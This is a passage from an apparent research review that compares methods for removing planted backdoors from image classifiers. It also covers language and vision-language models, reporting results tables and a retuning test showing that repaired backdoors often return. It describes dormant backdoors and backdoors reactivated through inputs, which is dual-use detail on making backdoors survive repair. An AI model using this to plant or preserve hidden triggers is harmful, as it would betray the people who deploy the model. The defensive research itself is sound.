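Zhu, Wei and colleagues favour large weights because, in all ten attacks they examined, neurons with longer weight vectors also had a higher trigger-activated change. FT-SAM shrank these neurons' weights the most. Part of the correlation may arise simply because a neuron with larger weights tends to respond more to any change in its input, though this needn't make the method less useful.

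With 5% clean data on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR over ten attacks to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. With 1% clean data, the average ASR was 2.18% for FT-SAM and 48.30% for plain fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-SAM's ASR averaged 1.16%, but accuracy fell by about four points.

FT-SAM closely resembles the second stage of TSBD, which averages the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at weights shifted to increase the loss. If TSBD used only the gradient at the shifted weights, the two methods would differ only in how they choose the shift.

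### Large learning rates

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) move the weights further by raising the learning rate. In their experiments, a rate of 0.1 removed backdoors within one pass over the data but reduced clean accuracy, while small rates preserved accuracy but left the backdoor in place. Their method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. After about ten passes, the peak drops to 0.001 for the rest of training, which lets the network settle.

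After 100 passes of conventional fine-tuning, a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with the Blended attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.1%. By default, super-fine-tuning uses a clean copy of the entire training set, and a defender with that much clean data could train a new network instead. The method still worked with 20% of the data, but with 10% the ASR on the Blended model was 95.4%. Sha and colleagues then raised the peak learning rate to 0.3 in the 10% setting, which removed almost all the backdoors but lowered the Blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. ULRL uses a clean set only 1% the size of the training set.

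Sha and colleagues also report that plain fine-tuning is often enough when people download a network trained on one task and fine-tune it for another, as many do. They took an image encoder with a planted backdoor and trained it, together with a new classifier, on a different dataset. After one pass, the ASR had dropped from 99.8% to 12.7%. This fits the account above, because on a new task the loss starts high and the gradients are large. The defender would have done this training anyway, so removing the backdoor takes no extra work.

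### Forgetting everything, then recovering the useful part

SEAM, introduced in *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), makes the network unlearn its ordinary task as well. The defender trains the network on a small sample of clean images, giving each image a new random wrong label on every pass. With ten classes, she stops when accuracy falls below 20%. She then trains on correctly labelled images until accuracy recovers.

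SEAM's training on random wrong labels resembles the clean unlearning in ULRL and TSBD, but those methods restore the original weights after the diagnosis, while SEAM keeps the damaged weights and repairs them. Clean unlearning also raises the loss without limit, and the easiest way to do that is often to predict the target class. With random wrong labels, the best the network can do is give each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 1/9, for a loss of $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. This objective doesn't favour the target class, and it gives the training a natural end.

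Zhu, Tang and colleagues argue that random labelling causes the most forgetting possible on a given set of clean images. Their proof relies on a linear approximation of the network around its current weights. They used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the digit dataset MNIST. For models from the TrojAI competition, a recovery set of 0.1% was enough.

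### TSBD against plain fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues gave both methods 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The cells give clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% / 95.03% | 89.96% / 1.48% | 90.72% / 1.37% |
| Blended | 93.47% / 99.92% | 92.78% / 96.11% | 91.61% / 2.61% |
| Input-Aware | 90.67% / 98.26% | 93.12% / 1.72% | 93.06% / 1.94% |
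| LF | 93.19% / 99.28% | 92.37% / 78.44% | 91.20% / 2.64% |
| SIG | 84.48% / 98.27% | 90.80% / 2.37% | 90.41% / 1.27% |
| SSBA | 92.88% / 97.86% | 92.14% / 74.79% | 91.57% / 1.66% |
| Trojan | 93.42% / 100.00% | 92.42% / 5.99% | 91.76% / 5.06% |
| WaNet | 91.25% / 89.73% | 93.48% / 17.10% | 93.26% / 0.88% |
| Average | 91.34% / 97.29% | 92.13% / 34.75% | 91.70% / 2.18% |

The average of 34.75% isn't typical of any of the eight models, because fine-tuning nearly matches TSBD on four of them, does moderately well on WaNet and fails on the other three. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't predict how well fine-tuning will work, so TSBD's consistency matters more than its average indicates.

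Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and on VGG19-BN. These are averages over seven or eight attacks:

| Dataset and network | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 56.22% / 99.19% | 55.63% / 40.94% | 53.83% / 1.01% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.90% / 92.19% | 98.39% / 44.90% | 97.43% / 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 88.09% / 86.60% | 89.47% / 27.09% | 89.76% / 5.06% |

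On Tiny-ImageNet, TSBD has a lower ASR than fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy is also 1.8 points lower. Its highest ASR on VGG19-BN is 13.29%, against the Input-Aware attack, compared with 13.08% after fine-tuning.

### How much the reset contributes

TSBD differs from plain fine-tuning in both its reset and its gradient penalty. An ablation that removes the penalty helps separate their effects. On the Blended, LF and SSBA attacks, fine-tuning alone left attack success rates of 75% to 96%, while a reset followed by ordinary fine-tuning left rates below 8%. The reset clearly accounts for most of the reduction on these attacks, and the penalty removes much of the remaining attack success.

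The ablation doesn't include the penalty without the reset. FT-SAM comes close to that missing test, because it resets nothing and uses a similar gradient. Lin and colleagues cite FT-SAM but don't compare TSBD with it. A rough comparison is possible using only the attacks that both papers tested with 5% clean data. The cells give the average change in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the average ASR:

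| Dataset | FT-SAM | TSBD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 attacks | +0.3 / 2.5% | +0.4 / 2.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 7 attacks | −4.2 / 1.0% | −2.4 / 1.0% |

The two groups used different backdoored models, so small differences between their results mean little. But on CIFAR-10, a method that selects no neurons seems to do about as well as one that resets selected neurons. Resetting may be one of several ways to change the network's weights enough to remove the backdoor, with some advantage in accuracy when there are many classes.

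Choosing neurons badly can make a repair worse. Zhu, Wei and colleagues pruned networks with fine-pruning's rule, which removes the neurons least active on clean images, and then applied FT-SAM. The attack success rate averaged 9.8% over eight attacks, compared with 2.4% for FT-SAM alone. On a clean-label attack, it was 33.76% with pruning and 3.52% without. When they pruned with ANP instead, the average was 2.0%.

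### ULRL with 1% clean data

Min, Pham and Sun compared ULRL with five other defences, giving each of them 1% of the training data. The next table shows three of the six. Fine-pruning is the closest to whole-model fine-tuning, because it trains the entire network after pruning one layer. The cells give the average change in clean accuracy, followed by the average ASR:

| Network and dataset | Fine-pruning | FST | ULRL |
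|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | +0.72 / 25.41% | +0.76 / 11.44% | +0.66 / 1.23% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | +5.84 / 39.97% | −4.40 / 7.44% | +5.18 / 2.54% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | −2.98 / 34.48% | −18.70 / 0.49% | +2.26 / 0.00% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | −8.79 / 45.57% | −32.67 / 3.53% | −1.68 / 0.00% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | +1.91 / 24.13% | +0.43 / 41.95% | −1.62 / 9.96% |
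| VGG19-BN, GTSRB | +0.95 / 33.40% | −14.23 / 0.00% | +0.02 / 5.70% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-100 | +0.92 / 34.86% | −25.37 / 0.00% | +0.15 / 0.00% |
| VGG19-BN, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.70 / 49.49% | −12.69 / 21.31% | −1.21 / 1.47% |

(The large gains on GTSRB and CIFAR-100 with PreAct-ResNet18 come from the Blind models, whose accuracy was very low before repair.)

ULRL does best on PreAct-ResNet18. It does worse on VGG19-BN, especially on CIFAR-10, where the ASR after ULRL was 25.72% for WaNet, 12.82% for the label-consistent attack and 12.47% for Input-Aware. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of the same WaNet model to 1.17% and gained more accuracy than ULRL. On BadNets, ULRL lost 7.11 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 7.79%. A single output neuron may be a smaller part of the backdoor mechanism in VGG19-BN, which ends in several linear layers, but Min, Pham and Sun don't investigate this.

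They also tested ULRL on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average over six CIFAR-10 attacks, the ASR fell from 94.06% to 0.55% and clean accuracy dropped by 2.14 points. The WaNet model in this test appears to be the one Lin and colleagues used, since both started with 89.12% accuracy and an ASR of 80.95%. ULRL raised the accuracy to 90.52% and cut the ASR to 0.99%. With five times as much clean data, TSBD reached 88.43% accuracy and an ASR of 1.59%.

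The ULRL paper doesn't compare ULRL with plain fine-tuning, so it doesn't show directly that the reset is necessary. The 1% results of Zhu, Wei and colleagues suggest that ULRL would have easily outperformed plain fine-tuning, which left an average ASR of 48.30% on their models. FT-SAM would have been a much stronger baseline.

On the eight CIFAR-10 models that the ULRL and TSBD papers probably share, with 1% clean data, TSBD averages 89.63% clean accuracy and an ASR of 2.87%, while ULRL averages 90.60% and 0.53%. This is some evidence for resetting very little when clean data is scarce. However, Min, Pham and Sun designed ULRL for that amount of data, and TSBD's default settings are for 5%.

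### Running times

All these repairs take minutes. Min, Pham and Sun and Lin and colleagues both used an RTX 3090 graphics card, but the two papers' timings may cover different steps. The times are in seconds:

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST | Min, Pham and Sun | 24 | 42 |
| ULRL | Min, Pham and Sun | 80 | 165 |
| ANP | Min, Pham and Sun | 614 | 1,682 |
| Fine-pruning | Min, Pham and Sun | 798 | 1,184 |
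| TSBD | Lin and colleagues | 159 | 269 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Lin and colleagues | 358 | 1,649 |

Plain fine-tuning is slower than TSBD, even though TSBD computes two gradients per step. This is probably because TSBD trains for 20 passes, while fine-tuning in this literature usually runs for 100. On CIFAR-10, TSBD's unlearning and retraining take about 21 seconds each, and loading and testing account for most of the rest of the running time. ULRL takes 780 seconds on ViT-B-16. Speed is a poor reason to choose between methods at this scale, although it would matter for much larger networks.

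### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

FST's collapse on Tiny-ImageNet seems to come from settings meant for a different situation. Min, Pham and Sun gave it very few training steps, as they did on CIFAR-100. It had about 60 steps to train 200 new output neurons, and its average clean accuracy fell from 56.33% to 23.66%. In its own paper, FST lost less than six points on this dataset with a pretrained Swin network. The VGG19-BN results on CIFAR-10 also conflict. Min, Pham and Sun report an average ASR of 41.95% after what they describe as the same reset, while FST's own paper reports 6.18%.

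Fine-pruning's results can depend heavily on its settings. On what is probably the same Blended model, it left an ASR of 99.26% in experiments by Lin and colleagues but 9.95% in those by Min, Pham and Sun, who gave it a fifth of the clean data. Min, Pham and Sun pruned until accuracy fell below 80%, so they may have pruned far more than Lin and colleagues.

Researchers sometimes adjust a baseline to improve its results. Lin and colleagues gave RNP 0.5% of the data because it failed with 5%. Min, Pham and Sun tried several pruning thresholds for ANP to balance low ASR with high clean accuracy.

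### Settings that depend on the attack success rate

That adjustment of ANP used information that no defender has, and the main methods have the same problem. Min, Pham and Sun found that ULRL left some backdoors partly active on VGG19-BN, so they doubled the learning rate to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and set it to 0.005 on GTSRB. They report that this eliminated the remaining ASR for three attacks. They also doubled the size of the clean set for the label-consistent attack on PreAct-ResNet18. Sha and colleagues raised their peak learning rate after the backdoor survived.

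A defender who chooses TSBD's learning rate by clean accuracy, which she can measure, may choose the wrong one. Averaged over eight attacks, clean accuracy was 92.50% with a learning rate of 0.001 and 91.70% with the default of 0.01. She would therefore choose 0.001, which leaves an average attack success rate of 7.12% instead of 2.18%, and 15.19% on the Blended attack.

A defender could reasonably use fixed default settings for TSBD, since its defaults worked on three datasets and two convolutional networks. Fixed defaults are less suitable for ULRL, whose learning rate on CIFAR-10 is 0.005 for PreAct-ResNet18 and 0.1 for VGG19-BN. A defender with a new network wouldn't know where in that twentyfold range to start.

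A defender could also plant her own backdoor, whose ASR she can measure. To detect backdoors in language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) proposes planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model. The defender also makes clean copies, then picks the settings that best tell the two groups apart. For a repair, she could plant a backdoor in the suspect network and raise the learning rate until the repair removes it. But the watermark experiments of Adi and colleagues suggest that backdoors added to a finished network are easier to remove, so settings that remove hers could still be too weak for the attacker's. Planting several kinds of trigger and choosing settings with a wide margin would help somewhat.

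### An independent test of other defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that most papers choose settings by experiment and give no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar case. They therefore ran every defence with the default settings in its official code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what some defences can do.

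Defences that worked well on small datasets often failed on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is a form of fine-tuning in which one fine-tuned copy of the network guides the training of another. It had the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, but it filters the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has only the finished network.

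Abad and colleagues also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. Lin and colleagues report no error bars, and most of the one- or two-point differences between methods in this section could be noise. The large differences, such as 96.11% against 2.61% on Blended, are much less likely to be noise.

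Their experiments don't include ULRL, TSBD, FST or FT-SAM, so they provide no direct evidence about selective resets. They are still a reason for caution, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Min, Pham and Sun tested their methods on a dataset larger than Tiny-ImageNet. For fair comparisons, Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method or putting the same effort into tuning each one.

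### When each approach is enough

| Method | Clean data in the tests | Where it was enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1% to 10% | Some attacks, such as BadNets and SIG; often when adapting a model to a new task | Blended, LF and SSBA; most attacks at low poisoning rates |
| FT-SAM | 1% to 10% | All ten CIFAR-10 attacks, with every ASR below 5% | Costs about four points of accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet |
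| Super-fine-tuning | 10% to 100% | A defender with at least 20% of the training data | With 10%, needs a higher learning rate that lowers accuracy |
| SEAM | 0.1% for forgetting, usually 10% for recovery | A defender with several thousand clean images | Needs far more CIFAR-10 data than ULRL |
| FST | 1% | Many CIFAR-10 attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 | Large accuracy losses with many classes and few training steps |
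| ULRL | 1% | Nearly all attacks on PreAct-ResNet18; ViT-B-16 on CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of up to 25.72% |
| TSBD | 0.5% to 10% | Attacks that survive plain fine-tuning, including Blended, LF and SSBA | Loses accuracy when clean data is scarce; less effective at 1% poisoning |

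## Testing whether the removed behaviour comes back

The comparisons between repairs have so far used the attack success rate (ASR), which can be low whether a repair has removed the backdoor mechanism or only disconnected it. A disconnected mechanism should take much less training to restore than a removed one, and the retuning test relies on this difference.

A researcher who knows the trigger trains the repaired network briefly on a few triggered images with the attacker's label, then measures the attack success rate on other triggered images. She does the same with a clean network, one that never saw poisoned data. If the repair removed the whole mechanism, the repaired network should learn the backdoor no faster than the clean one. If it learns much faster, it has probably kept something from the original poisoning.

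Researchers can use this test to compare repair methods, but a defender can't run it on a suspicious model because she doesn't have the trigger.

### Why a leftover detector speeds up relearning

Suppose the researcher trains on one triggered truck $x'$ labelled "airplane". As in relearning from clean images, each step adds a multiple of the image's features to the airplane neuron's weights. With step size $\eta$ and a current airplane probability of $p_0$, the airplane score of a different triggered image $x''$ rises by

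$$\eta\,(1-p_0)\;\phi(\theta;x')\cdot\phi(\theta;x'')$$

The inner product of two triggered images' features determines how much training on one changes the network's output on the other. For example, a feature extractor might have three features that respond to the trigger, trucks and ships, in that order. If it still detects the trigger, a triggered truck might have the features $(3,1,0)$ and a triggered ship $(3,0,1)$. Their inner product is 9, so training on the truck also raises the ship's airplane score. If it doesn't detect the trigger, the features are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and their inner product is zero. The training step then affects only trucks, and the clean trucks in the training data soon reverse it.

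In practice, retuning also changes the feature extractor, so even a clean network can eventually learn to detect the trigger. The test works only if retuning stops before that happens.

### Five repairs under the test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied the test to five repairs, including FST, which four of the five authors had introduced a year earlier.

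On CIFAR-10, the researchers retuned each network for five passes over 1,000 images. Almost all of these were clean, to preserve accuracy. The number containing the trigger was five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack. At the default poisoning rate of 5%, the original training set had 2,500 poisoned images, so retuning used at most 0.4% of that number.

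The five repairs were ANP, FT-SAM, FST, I-BAU and BTI-DBF. I-BAU trains the network to resist harmful perturbations of clean images. BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the network on images that contain it, with their correct labels. The two controls were a network trained without poison and a backdoored network repaired by fine-tuning on images that contain the true trigger, with their correct labels.

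The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning. Each cell shows the ASR before retuning, followed by the ASR after it:

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% / 100% | 0.30% / 54.93% | 0.44% / 82.74% | 0.92% / 97.92% |
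| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% / 100% | 2.01% / 78.93% | 4.80% / 72.20% | 3.14% / 97.91% |
| FST | 0.78% / 100% | 0.81% / 99.87% | 0.63% / 85.53% | 0.41% / 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% / 100% | 0.00% / 99.80% | 2.46% / 68.57% | 2.64% / 99.97% |

All five repairs look successful until retuning. For the Blended attack, retuning on a single triggered image brought the ASR of the repaired networks to between 55% and 100%, while the same image brought the clean network's ASR to 8.12%.

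A repaired network's attack success rate (ASR) before retuning doesn't predict its ASR afterwards. Of the five repairs, FST had the lowest average ASR before retuning (0.66%) and the second highest afterwards (93.94%). Min, Qin and colleagues report that, in a broader average, retuning raised ASR by about 82 percentage points for ANP and about 85 for FST.

The pattern held at 10% poisoning, on the larger networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The tests on those two datasets used 10 to 35 triggered images, depending on the attack. But on ResNet-50, the BadNets model that I-BAU had repaired reached only 17.94%. At 1% poisoning, ANP's Blended model reached 0.82%, lower than the clean network's 2.77%. By this test, ANP removed that backdoor, so pruning can do more than hide one.

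### What FST's result implies about location

FST is the most informative of the five for selective resets because it replaces the entire classifier layer with random weights before retraining. The ASR still returned to between 85% and 100% on the four attacks. The reset would have erased a backdoor that depended only on the classifier layer, so whatever allowed it to return must have survived in the feature extractor, even though FST trains that too.

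This agrees with two earlier findings. When Adi and colleagues retrained watermarked networks and then put the original output layer back, much of the watermark returned. In the FST paper's feature plots, triggered images still formed their own group after the repair.

Another possible explanation is that a network with a recently trained classifier layer might be easier to teach anything, including a backdoor it had never seen. The clean control doesn't rule this out, because it kept its original classifier layer. However, backdoors also returned after ANP and FT-SAM, which keep the old classifier layer, so fast relearning doesn't require a new one. I think leftover features are the better explanation, but applying FST to a clean network and then retuning it would settle the question.

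ANP prunes neurons in the feature extractor, but most of the backdoors it removed came back, so changing the feature extractor isn't enough to keep a backdoor from returning. ANP's ranking of neurons may have missed some that detect the trigger, or the remaining neurons may have carried enough of the same information to restore the backdoor.

### The straight line back to the backdoored weights

Min, Qin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights between the backdoored network and the repaired one. If $W_0$ holds all the backdoored weights and $W_1$ all the repaired ones, the points on the straight line between them are

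$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At $t=0.5$, for example, each weight is the average of its backdoored and repaired values. Every point on the line is a complete network with its own measurable error. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low along the whole line between them. A barrier is a stretch of the line where the error rises above its level at both ends.

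They measured the attack success rate (ASR) at points along the line between the repaired and backdoored weights. For the network repaired with the true trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other repairs, it tended to exceed 20% once they made up more than half. They conclude that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network, so a little retuning can restore the backdoor.

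They also conclude that the backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins (low-error regions), but the evidence for this is weaker. The ASR is near 100% at one end of the line between the networks and near zero at the other, so the backdoor error has to rise somewhere along it, whether or not there is a barrier. On clean images they found almost no barrier, so the two networks seem to share one low-error region for ordinary classification, and the clean loss would not stop training from moving between them.

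The distance along the line at which the backdoor reappears is the more useful finding, but retuning doesn't have to follow a straight line, and the networks differ in other ways. Deliberately changing this distance would test the explanation better.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min, Qin and colleagues propose, makes that change. It computes each training gradient at a point shifted towards the backdoored weights, then uses the gradient to update the current weights:

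$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r\cup D_t}\;\mathcal{L}\!\left(f\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x\right),\,y\right)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network and $D_t$ is the clean set. The set $D_r$ contains correctly labelled images with BTI-DBF's approximate trigger, because a defender doesn't have the real trigger. The number $\rho$ sets the size of the shift.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with backdoored values $(1,0)$ and current values $(0.2,0.6)$. The difference from the current to the backdoored weights is $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has length 1. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM computes the gradient at $(0.6,0.3)$, halfway back to the backdoored weights, and uses it to update the current weights.

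FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. PAM shifts the weights towards the backdoored network, where the backdoor is partly active again, so the images in $D_r$ produce larger gradients.

The next table compares PAM with FST and a clean network. The last three columns give the average ASR after retuning, over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets:

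| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | Never poisoned | FST | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% poisoning | 94.57% / 92.68% | 2.7% | 93.9% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoning | 92.03% / 92.25% | 2.7% | 91.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% poisoning | 94.14% / 92.38% | 3.8% | 80.4% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% poisoning | 89.60% / 87.76% | 3.1% | 81.1% | 4.5% |
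| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% poisoning | 78.83% / 75.56% | 0.9% | 84.5% | 0.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% poisoning | 73.10% / 68.23% | 1.4% | 77.1% | 7.5% |

Networks treated with PAM relearn the backdoor almost as slowly as clean ones. PAM's worst results were against SSBA, with an attack success rate of about 14% after retuning in both the ResNet-50 and Tiny-ImageNet experiments.

The paper reports that PAM lowers clean accuracy by around two points. That is about right for CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Repairing with the true trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.1 and 2.4 points on those datasets, so a thorough repair doesn't have to lose as much accuracy as PAM does.

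Varying $\rho$ supports the explanation based on distance. For Blended on ResNet-18, the ASR after retuning was 33.29% with $\rho=0.1$, 10.06% with 0.3, 2.69% with 0.5 and 0.30% with 0.9. Clean accuracy after the repair fell from 94.03% to 91.99% over the same range. The direction of the shift seems to matter too. When Min, Qin and colleagues trained on the same approximate triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, the ASR after retuning was at least 92% on all four attacks. (On Blended, though, that combination had left an ASR of 42.49% even before retuning.)

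PAM's setting $\rho$ still depends on the attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack she faces. On CIFAR-10, $\rho$ was 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. Min, Qin and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%, which a defender could do with only clean images.

### A later test with ten attacks

PAM did much worse in a later comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a different group from the one that developed FT-SAM. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, including several that make triggered and clean images hard to separate. Their own method, BI-BAU, trains the network on altered images that should activate the backdoor while still showing their original content, and gives them their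 correct labels. The table shows averages over the ten attacks:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – |
| True trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
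| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to its approximate triggers. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger poorly when the backdoor's features are entangled with clean ones, and PAM then trains against the wrong pattern. This explanation is plausible for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, where PAM's ASR after retuning was 82.50%. It is less convincing for BadNets, where the ASR was 58.10%, because PAM's own paper reported 1.47% with the same type of network, dataset and poisoning rate.

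The two papers disagree in the other direction about ANP. After retuning, the BadNets model repaired with ANP had an ASR of 100% in the earlier paper and 3.60% in the later one. Both groups used five triggered images, so that number doesn't explain the difference. The clean images mixed in with them may. Zhu and colleagues give these as 0.02% of the training set, which would be only ten images on CIFAR-10, although this may be a misprint for 2%. The backdoored models and the repair settings probably differed as well.

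Refool's ASR was 70.80% after retuning, even when the repair used the true trigger. The repair may not have removed the backdoor, or any network may be able to learn it from two examples. Zhu and colleagues say that clean networks resist retuning, but their table doesn't include a clean network for each attack, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

BI-BAU works almost as well as repairing with the true trigger, but it lowers clean accuracy by about six points, twice the drop from repairing with the true trigger. Zhu and colleagues also tested it against attacks designed to merge the backdoor's features with those of the target class. BI-BAU kept the average ASR after retuning at 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. When the backdoor and the clean task share features, a repair may be unable to remove the backdoor without damaging performance on the clean task.

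### Backdoors that return without poisoned retraining

A disconnected backdoor mechanism can be a risk even if nobody trains the model again. Retuning requires access to the weights, as when someone publishes a repaired model for others to fine-tune. But Min, Qin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can reactivate a repaired backdoor through the inputs alone. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average across the repaired models, while clean networks were largely unaffected.

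Some attackers design backdoors that later training will activate. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes a backdoor that stays dormant, even when the trigger is present, until the owner fine-tunes the model on clean data. Other attacks, such as the one in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), stay dormant until the owner makes the model forget some of its training data.

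A dormant backdoor makes the ASR unreliable even for someone who knows the trigger, because the ASR is already low before any repair. Fine-tuning on clean data, the simplest repair, could also activate the backdoor. Researchers therefore need to check whether a backdoor returns during ordinary clean training. Nguyen and colleagues made this kind of check when they gave their repaired malware classifiers an extra 20 passes. But a backdoor that doesn't return during clean training could still return quickly once a few triggered examples appear in the training data, so the retuning test is also necessary.

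### What a fair test needs

The conflicting results for ANP and PAM suggest that the retuning test needs a standard protocol. Most importantly, every attack needs a clean network as a control, because some triggers are easier to learn than others. The number of triggered examples also matters, since every network fails the test with too many and may pass with too few. Min, Qin and colleagues found that using ten triggered BadNets images instead of five would have significantly raised even a clean network's ASR.

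Ideally, the control would be a network trained the same way but without poisoned data, then put through the same repair. Resetting and retraining neurons could change how quickly a network learns anything new, and a clean network that skipped the repair doesn't control for that. Teaching the repaired network an unrelated trigger would also help. If it learned that trigger as quickly as the original, the speed would be weak evidence that any of the old backdoor remained.

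The network repaired with the true trigger is less suitable as a neutral control because its repair trained it to give triggered images their correct labels. It may therefore resist relearning the backdoor even if it still detects the trigger. In the first of the two studies, it ended with a lower ASR on Blended than the clean network did. A low ASR after retuning can mean either that the mechanism is gone or that the network still detects the trigger but has been strongly trained not to act on it.

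Every repair also has to be tested with the same retraining budget, including the number of triggered images, the clean images mixed with them, the learning rate and the number of steps. Researchers should set this budget using the clean control before they see how the repaired models perform, so that they can't choose one that favours their own method.

Each test also needs several random seeds. Min, Qin and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds but did not report how much the results varied. Their Blended test used a single triggered image, so the result could depend heavily on which image it was.

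Finally, a curve of the ASR over training steps would be more informative than the final ASR alone. In the test on BadNets with ResNet-18, all five repairs finished at 100%, so the final ASR doesn't distinguish them, even though one network might have reached that level after ten steps and another after a hundred. A curve would also show how much longer the clean network needs to reach, say, 50%.

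*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrains repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples and plots the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of examples rather than the number of training steps. Models repaired with fine-pruning or CLP regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of models repaired with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, rose much more slowly. The comparison doesn't include a never-poisoned model, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify's model relearns the backdoor as slowly as a clean one would learn it.

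### ULRL and TSBD remain untested

There seems to be no published retuning test of ULRL or TSBD, and neither of the two comparisons above includes them.

FST's result is a reason to expect ULRL to do badly, because ULRL's reset is smaller than FST's and also leaves the feature extractor intact. It is unknown whether ULRL's retraining changes the features enough to make up for this. The retraining probably changes them less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where ULRL's penalty and learning rate are very small.

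It is harder to predict whether backdoors would return after TSBD. Its reset extends into the feature extractor, which should damage the trigger detector directly. But most backdoors returned after ANP, which also disables neurons there, and after FT-SAM, which closely resembles TSBD's retraining stage. TSBD combines the two approaches, which might make backdoors less likely to return. The test would take little extra work because the repairs and the retuning are short.

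## Measuring what is left inside the network

The retuning test measures how fast a repaired network relearns its backdoor, which is only indirect evidence of what the network still contains. A researcher who has the trigger and suitable networks for comparison can examine the activations and weights directly.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which measures how closely a repaired network's response to triggered images resembles that of the backdoored network it came from. Calculating it requires the true trigger, the backdoored network $A$, the repaired network $D$ and a clean network $C$.

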